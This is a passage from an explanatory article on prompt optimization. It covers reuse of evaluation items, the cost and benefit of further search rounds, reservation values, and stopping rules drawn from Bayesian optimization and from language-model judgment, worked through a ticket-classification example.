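Some optimizers compromise by rotating the evaluation items. *CRAFT* (2026) divides its validation data into eight subsets and uses a different one in each of eight rounds. A prompt that survives several rounds is scored on several subsets, which gradually corrects a first score that was high by luck. However, its average then covers different items from a new prompt's average, so the comparison between them is no longer fully paired. If the search runs for more than eight rounds, the subsets repeat and the reuse problem returns.

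A batch of fresh items can also serve first as evidence and then as feedback for analyzing later batches. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, apply this idea to agents that analyze randomized experiments. Their rule, Lock Before Reveal, fixes the analysis of a batch before the agent sees its outcomes. In simulated experiments with no real effect, agents that repeatedly changed their analysis of the same data reported a significant effect 11.1% of the time, instead of the nominal 5%. Lock Before Reveal reduced this to 6.8%, similar to the 7.5% for the agents' first analyses, before they had seen any results.

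The ticket company could do the same by freezing a challenger, testing it on a new batch and then showing the proposer its failures on that batch. The company would need new tickets for each test but no separate development set.

It could also reuse one set until the detectable gain becomes too large, then replace the whole set. Suppose it reserves half of its 5% error budget for a second set of 2,000 tickets. By round 10, with two acceptances, the detectable gain on the first set is 5.5 points. In the first round on the second set it is 3.4 points, because the count of histories starts again. Adding the new tickets to the old ones and continuing the original count would reduce the detectable gain only to about 3.8 points. Replacing the set also lets the proposer read the failures on the 2,000 old tickets.

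## Deciding whether another round is worth its cost

Another round is worth running if its expected gain is worth more than the round costs. Let g be the expected change in true accuracy in points, V the value of one point, and C the cost of the round. The search should continue while

$$gV > C.$$

The gain g has to account for the damage from false acceptances. The recent rise in the selection score can't be used in place of g because it includes inflation. C covers labels, calls to the model and the proposer, and staff time. V depends on how much people use the product and how long the prompt will stay in service.

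### The price of a point

With the 5% test on 770 fresh tickets, the ticket company gains about 0.32 points a round, or one point for every 2,400 tickets. If only one challenger in fifty is better, the gain falls to

$$0.02 \times 4 \times 0.80 - 0.98 \times 2 \times 0.002 \approx 0.06 \text{ points},$$

and one point takes about 13,000 tickets.

Suppose the company receives 100,000 tickets a month, each wrong classification costs $0.50 of staff time, and the prompt will be in use for a year. Each percentage point of accuracy gained then prevents 1,000 errors a month and saves $6,000 over the year. If a fresh labelled ticket costs $1, including running both prompts on it, a round costs $770. The round saves about $1,900 on average if one challenger in ten is better, but only about $360 if one in fifty is. It breaks even when about 4% of challengers are better.

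| Test | Tickets per point, one in ten better | Tickets per point, one in fifty better | Break-even share of better challengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% test on 770 tickets | 2,400 | 13,000 | 4.1% |
| Betting test, b = 0.2 | 750 | 3,500 | 1.2% |

A test that needs fewer evaluations therefore justifies a longer search with the same proposer. The figures for the betting test again assume that the bet suits the true gain.

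### Reservation values

The economist Martin Weitzman published an exact solution to a simpler version of this problem, called *Pandora's box*, in 1979. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) gives a modern account. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with a known cost of opening and a known distribution of rewards. The searcher opens boxes one at a time, can stop at any point, and keeps only the best reward found.

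Each box has a *reservation value* G, the reward already in hand that would make the searcher indifferent to opening it. For a box with reward v and cost c,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(v - G,\,0)] = c.$$

The optimal policy is to open the box with the highest reservation value and stop when the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation value of every unopened box.

In Scully and Terenin's example, a searcher holds a reward of 10 and can open one or both of two boxes at a cost of 1 each. The first contains 14 half the time and the second contains 18 a fifth of the time; otherwise they are empty. Opening only the first box gains the searcher 1 on average after its cost, and opening only the second gains 0.6. But the second box has the higher reservation value, 13 compared with 12, so the searcher should open it first. That order yields 11.4 on average, compared with 11.3 for the reverse. Looking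 one step ahead therefore gives the wrong order here, but it gives the right time to stop, because a box is worth opening on its own exactly when its reservation value exceeds the reward in hand.

Suppose the ticket company's proposer ignored the incumbent and wrote a 74% prompt one time in ten and something below 70% otherwise. If a round costs 0.13 points ($770 at $6,000 a point), the reservation value G solves 0.10 × (74 − G) = 0.13, so G is 72.7%. The company should keep drawing until it finds the 74% prompt, however many failures come first, because the distribution is known and failures don't change the odds of the next draw.

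If the proposer edits the incumbent instead, every improvement raises the reservation value, which stays 2.7 points above the incumbent, so the search would never end under the assumptions of the ticket example. A real search ends because good challengers become rarer, or because the company learns that they were rarer than it thought.

Weitzman's solution depends on four assumptions:

- The searcher knows the distribution of rewards. A prompt optimizer has to estimate it from its own log.
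- Opening a box reveals its exact reward. A test on a few hundred tickets gives a noisy score.
- The boxes are independent. Challengers are often edits of one another, and the proposer writes them in response to earlier results.
- Earlier finds remain available. This mostly holds, since old prompts are easy to store, but their scores go out of date if the tickets or the underlying model change.

Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. For example, *The Staged Pandora's Box* (2026) develops reservation values for searches that can use both low-resource approximate evaluations and more resource-intensive ones. The biggest problem for prompts is not knowing the distribution.

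### Estimating the share of better challengers

A count of survived challenges limits how often the proposer's challengers win. Dividing that limit by the power of the test turns it into a limit on how many are worth finding. If a share w of challengers is better by 4 points and the test detects such an improvement 80% of the time, the probability of 20 failures in a row is at most $(1 - 0.8w)^{20}$. Setting this to 5% gives

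$$w = \frac{1 - 0.05^{1/20}}{0.8} \approx 17\%.$$

The company can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about one challenger in six was worth accepting, provided it fixed the number of challengers in advance. The same streak is much weaker evidence when the test has low power. The 5% test on 100 tickets has only 22% power, so after 20 failures up to 63% of challengers could still be worth accepting. The result also applies only to improvements of the chosen size. Even on 770 tickets, the test detects a 1-point improvement only about 15% of the time, so after 20 failures up to nine challengers in ten could still be 1 point better.

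An upper bound isn't the right basis for the economic decision, though. Lowering it to the break-even share of 4% would take about 90 failures and $69,000 of tickets, when a point is worth $6,000. The company should use its best estimate of w instead. Suppose it starts out expecting one better challenger in ten, and gives this belief the same weight as ten past challengers. After k failures of a test with 80% power, its estimate is approximately

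$$w \approx \frac{1}{10 + 0.8k}.$$

This falls to the break-even share after about 18 failures. With the betting test, it takes about 90, because each round costs so much less. These numbers work like the k in a survival rule, but they follow from the cost of a round, the value of a point, the power of the test and the initial belief. The company should treat them as slightly too low, because a success in the next round would also raise its estimate and could make several later rounds worthwhile.

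The calculation assumes that w stays constant. In Hu and Tang's runs with a newer model, the first round brought nearly the whole gain, so an estimate of w that counts that round would be far too high for later rounds. It is safer to estimate w from the rounds since the last acceptance, or to give older rounds less weight.

### More rounds or more items

For a given number of tickets, the company can also choose between testing many challengers roughly and testing a few precisely. The next table uses the Bayes threshold for each test size. It leaves out the cost of the proposer, and including that cost would favor fewer, larger tests.

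| Tickets per challenger | Tickets per point, one in ten better | Tickets per point, one in fifty better |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,600 | 80,000 |
| 200 | 1,300 | 20,000 |
| 400 | 1,500 | 12,000 |
| 770 | 2,200 | 13,000 |

Tests on about 200 tickets are the most efficient when one challenger in ten is better. If only one in fifty is better, the most efficient size is about 500, and tests on 100 tickets are too small to be useful. Good challengers become rarer as a search goes on, so later tests should be larger.

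BudgetAPO, the optimizer from *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, makes this choice once, at the start. From its 16-call noise estimate, it sets the number of items s so that a single prompt's score has a standard error of about 10 points, within limits of 10 and 30 items. With a budget of B calls and k candidates a round, the number of rounds is then

$$T = \left\lfloor \frac{B - 16 - s}{k\,s} \right\rfloor.$$

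With 250 calls and two candidates a round, this allows 11 rounds on 10 items or 4 rounds on 25.

In tests on seven tasks with a budget of 250 calls, BudgetAPO had the highest average score for each of the five models. GEPA returned the starting prompt unchanged in 86% of its runs because its first validation pass used most or all of the budget. The evidence for adapting s to the noise is weaker. It improved the average score by 1.8 points over fixing s at 20 items, but about two thirds of this gain came from one question-answering task. On that task, BudgetAPO chose 10 items, which allowed 11 rounds instead of 5, so the benefit came from searching more.

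On the main test model, Gemma-4-31B, BudgetAPO averaged 68.4% with 100 calls, 71.6% with 250 and 71.6% with 1,000. The first increase took about 47 calls per point, and the last 750 calls added nothing. This seems to favor stopping BudgetAPO at 250 calls, but more calls could still help a different optimizer, since GEPA rose from 67.1% to 71.9% over the same range. BudgetAPO may have stalled because of lock-in, since it reuses at most 30 items.

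The method suits searches that begin with a poor prompt, and all of these runs started from "You are a helpful assistant." For the ticket prompt, BudgetAPO's formula would give 21 tickets and a limit of five rounds. A greedy rule using 21 fresh tickets would accept 57% of the good challengers and 33% of the bad ones, with an average loss of about 0.36 points per challenger.

### Stopping rules from Bayesian optimization

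*Bayesian optimization* is a family of methods for tuning numerical settings when each evaluation is slow or expensive. It fits a probabilistic model, usually a *Gaussian process*, to the results so far. For each untested setting, the model predicts a score and how uncertain that prediction is. These predictions can be used to calculate how much further search might improve the score. A prompt optimizer's log contains only past results, not predictions.

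Makarova, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization*, stop the search when the largest plausible remaining gain is smaller than the error of the evaluation itself. They work with error rates, so lower is better. The model gives every setting an upper and a lower confidence bound, and the remaining gain is at most

$$\bar r = \min_{\text{tested}} \text{upper bound} - \min_{\text{all}} \text{lower bound}.$$

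If every measured score is within ε of the truth, the chosen setting is at most $2\varepsilon + \bar r$ worse than the best one. Once $\bar r$ is below ε, most of that limit comes from measurement error, which more search can't reduce. Makarova and colleagues estimate the error from *cross-validation*, which trains and tests the model on several splits of the data.

They tested the rule on 19 small datasets by tuning random forests and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees. The table compares each rule with a full run of 200 evaluations.

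| Stopping rule | Time saved, random forest | Time saved, XGBoost | Relative increase in test error, random forest | Relative increase in test error, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds without improvement | 84% | 84% | 3.1% | 5.1% |
| 30 rounds without improvement | 69% | 67% | 2.2% | 2.6% |
| 50 rounds without improvement | 50% | 50% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Remaining gain below the error | 32% | 14% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
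| Same rule, looser threshold | 58% | 22% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

The rule loses much less accuracy than counting rounds without improvement, mostly because it stops later. But on random forests, the version with the looser threshold saved more time and lost less accuracy than waiting for 50 rounds without improvement, so it stopped at better times.

The bound is less reliable than its theory suggests. In a separate test on neural networks with a user-set tolerance of one percentage point, all 200 runs stopped early, but in 41 of them the remaining gain was larger than the tolerance.

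The ticket company's prompt scores have a standard error of 4.6 points on 100 tickets. The rule would therefore end a search for 4-point improvements before it began if it were applied to prompts. Labelling more tickets might make more sense than giving up.

*Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds* (Wilson, 2024) replaces the worst-case gap with a probability. The user chooses a tolerance ε and a risk δ, and the search stops when the best setting found so far has at least a 1 − δ chance, under the model, of being within ε of the optimum. To estimate this chance, the algorithm draws many complete score functions that fit the data, finds the optimum of each, and counts how often the setting is within ε of it.

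Wilson's rule worked as intended when the model was correct. On functions of four variables with moderate noise, runs typically stopped after 86 evaluations, and 96% of them met the tolerance. A rule based on the gap between confidence bounds, like that of Makarova and colleagues but with a fixed threshold, typically ran to the cap of 256. But on one standard test function, the model overestimated the function's smoothness in a third of the runs, and those runs settled on a local optimum. Wilson's rule stopped after about 40 evaluations on that function, and only 64% of runs met the tolerance. He recommends cautious model assumptions and a large fixed budget as a backup.

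*Regret-Based (ε, δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization* (Wang, Wang and Wei, 2026) derives a stopping rule for an algorithm that always tests the setting with the highest upper confidence bound. The true optimum is unlikely to exceed that bound, and the tested setting is unlikely to fall below its own lower bound. The tested setting therefore falls short of the optimum by at most about the width of its confidence interval, which is $2\sqrt{\beta}$ times the model's standard deviation at that setting, where β grows with the number of evaluations. The search stops when this width is below the tolerance.

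The standard version is very cautious. With one setting to tune, δ = 5% and the formula's other constants set to 1, $2\sqrt{\beta}$ is about 13 after 50 evaluations, so guaranteeing a result within 1 point of the optimum would require a standard deviation of 0.08 points. The paper's tighter bound lowers the multiplier to roughly 11. The guarantee still assumes that the true function is a random draw from the chosen Gaussian process.

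None of these three rules includes the cost of an evaluation. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) returns to Pandora's box and proposes stopping the search when no untested setting has an expected improvement greater than its cost. This is the same as stopping when the best result so far beats every remaining reservation value, except that the model recalculates these values after each evaluation. The user has to put cost and accuracy in the same unit. For example, someone willing to use 1,000 seconds of computing to gain one percentage point of accuracy would count each second as 0.001 percentage points.

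If the search also uses a matching rule to pick the next setting, the expected improvement from each evaluation is worth at least its cost. Xie and colleagues use this to prove that the expected total loss (the remaining gap to the optimum plus all costs) is never higher than if the search had stopped after its first evaluation. This guarantee is modest, but many other combinations of search and stopping rules did not meet it in the experiments.

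On a benchmark of 35 tuning tasks, Xie and colleagues' stopping rule was among the best three of seven on 21 to 28 tasks, depending on the search method and how heavily time was weighted. On two of three image-classification tasks, stopping after five evaluations without improvement gave a lower total loss than their rule. They leave noisy evaluations, such as those in prompt search, to future work.

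### Models of prompt quality

To use these rules, a prompt optimizer would need a model that predicts the quality of untested prompts. *TextBO* (Kang and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) treats prompt search as Bayesian optimization, but its model of prompt quality is only implicit in a language model. The language model reads the earlier results, proposes several edits and picks the most promising one for a real evaluation. Kang and Yoganarasimhan prove that, under certain conditions, this moves the prompt in the same direction as a method based on upper confidence bounds. *TextBO* can use evaluations efficiently, but it produces no predicted gain or margin of error to compare with the cost of another round.

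Wang, Moazeni and Klabjan (2025), in *SOPL*, use an explicit model. They describe each prompt by a list of features and use Bayesian regression to predict its score, so a result for one prompt also provides information about similar prompts. They choose the next prompt by its *knowledge gradient*, the amount by which one more evaluation should raise the best predicted score:

$$\text{KG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{best predicted score after the evaluation}\right] - \text{best predicted score now}.$$

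This approach, called sequential optimal learning, outperformed the alternatives on tasks where a prompt must convey an instruction and only a few evaluations are possible.

The knowledge gradient could also serve as a stopping rule. The search would end when the next round's knowledge gradient, multiplied by the value of a point, is below the round's cost. This rule would apply only to prompts that the features can describe. Even when no combination of the listed features looks worth testing, a language model might still write a useful instruction that none of them captures.

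### Asking a language model whether to stop

*SelfAI* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a system for running scientific experiments automatically, leaves the stopping decision to a language model. The model receives all completed trials and a list of the untested configurations. It then assesses whether all promising configurations have been tried, whether the remaining ones are unlikely to do better, and whether the best result has improved significantly. The search stops if all three answers are yes.

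The experiments covered 12 tasks with between 9 and 2,000 recorded configurations. The table shows averages for some of the models, along with a simpler prompt that asks whether to stop but lists no criteria.

| Method | Share of trials used | How often it found the best configuration |
|---|---|---|
| SelfAI with GPT4-o3-mini | 40% | 86% |
| SelfAI with Qwen2.5-7B | 39% | 79% |
| SelfAI with Qwen2.5-72B | 71% | 86% |
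| SelfAI with DeepSeek-R1-7B | 31% | 50% |
| Simple question, no criteria | 46% | 64% |
| Grid search, no stopping rule | 100% | 100% |

When the search missed the best configuration, the best result it found was typically within 1% of the optimum. But the language model chose both which configurations to try and when to stop, so the results don't isolate the quality of its stopping decisions. The grid search and Bayesian optimization baselines had no stopping rule, and the study didn't compare SelfAI with a rule based on counting failures or with any statistical rule. The success rates are all multiples of one fourteenth, so the difference between 86% and 64% is only three cases.

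When a model stops searching is weak evidence of whether it has found the best configuration. On a house-price prediction task with 162 configurations, GPT4-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1-70B both stopped after about three trials, but only GPT4-o3-mini had found the best one.

A prompt search would be harder for SelfAI. Its tasks had a finite list of options and used previously recorded results, which added no fresh noise, whereas a prompt optimizer can't show the model a list of prompts that haven't been written. Under the third criterion, a model that follows the instructions will never stop if the starting prompt is so good that nothing beats it, because the best result never improves. The models in these experiments are old, and current ones may judge better. A company could check this without running new searches by having a model read the logs of finished ones round by round and comparing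 its decisions with the held-out gains that followed. Until then, a language model is more useful for finding problems that a counter misses, such as a proposer that keeps rewording the same idea, than for deciding when to stop.

### Reopening a stopped search

An estimate of w, like a survival count, applies only to one proposer working on one prompt for one task.

After 18 failures, the ticket company estimates that its proposer succeeds about 4% of the time. If it expects a different proposer to succeed one time in ten, the next round is worth $1,900 again and the search should resume. But the company shouldn't reset its estimate completely, since the first proposer may have failed because little was left to improve. If a second and third proposer also fail, that becomes the more likely explanation.

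Changing the proposer may not help much. In the BudgetAPO experiments, replacing GLM-5 with Qwen-3.5-27B changed the average over seven tasks only from 71.2% to 70.6%. Results for single tasks differed more, with one falling from 76.5% to 70.5%, but each figure comes from a single run. Restarting from a different prompt is similarly uncertain. It makes most sense when the log contains many small variations on one idea, and the company can limit the risk by keeping the incumbent and requiring the new search's winner to beat it.

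Drift is a stronger reason to reopen a search, because it can undo gains the company has already made. In the BudgetAPO experiments, optimized prompts gained 7.1 points on the task they were written for and lost an average of 0.3 points on four other tasks. A change in the mix of tickets is usually milder than a switch to another task, but a prompt with many specific rules could lose part of its advantage in the same way. A new version of the underlying model can have a similar effect.

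The company can watch for this by labelling a random sample of new tickets. With 200 tickets, the standard error is 3.2 points, so a test at the 5% level would detect a drop of about 8 points 80% of the time. Detecting a 4-point drop as reliably would take about 800 tickets. If accuracy has fallen, the company should first rescore its best archived prompts on recent tickets, since one of them may now beat the incumbent and testing them requires no new proposals.

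A search can also become worthwhile again without any change to the prompt. If the number of tickets doubles, a point is worth $12,000, and the break-even share falls from 4.1% to 2.1%. The company would then stop after about 46 failures instead of 18, so it should resume the search.
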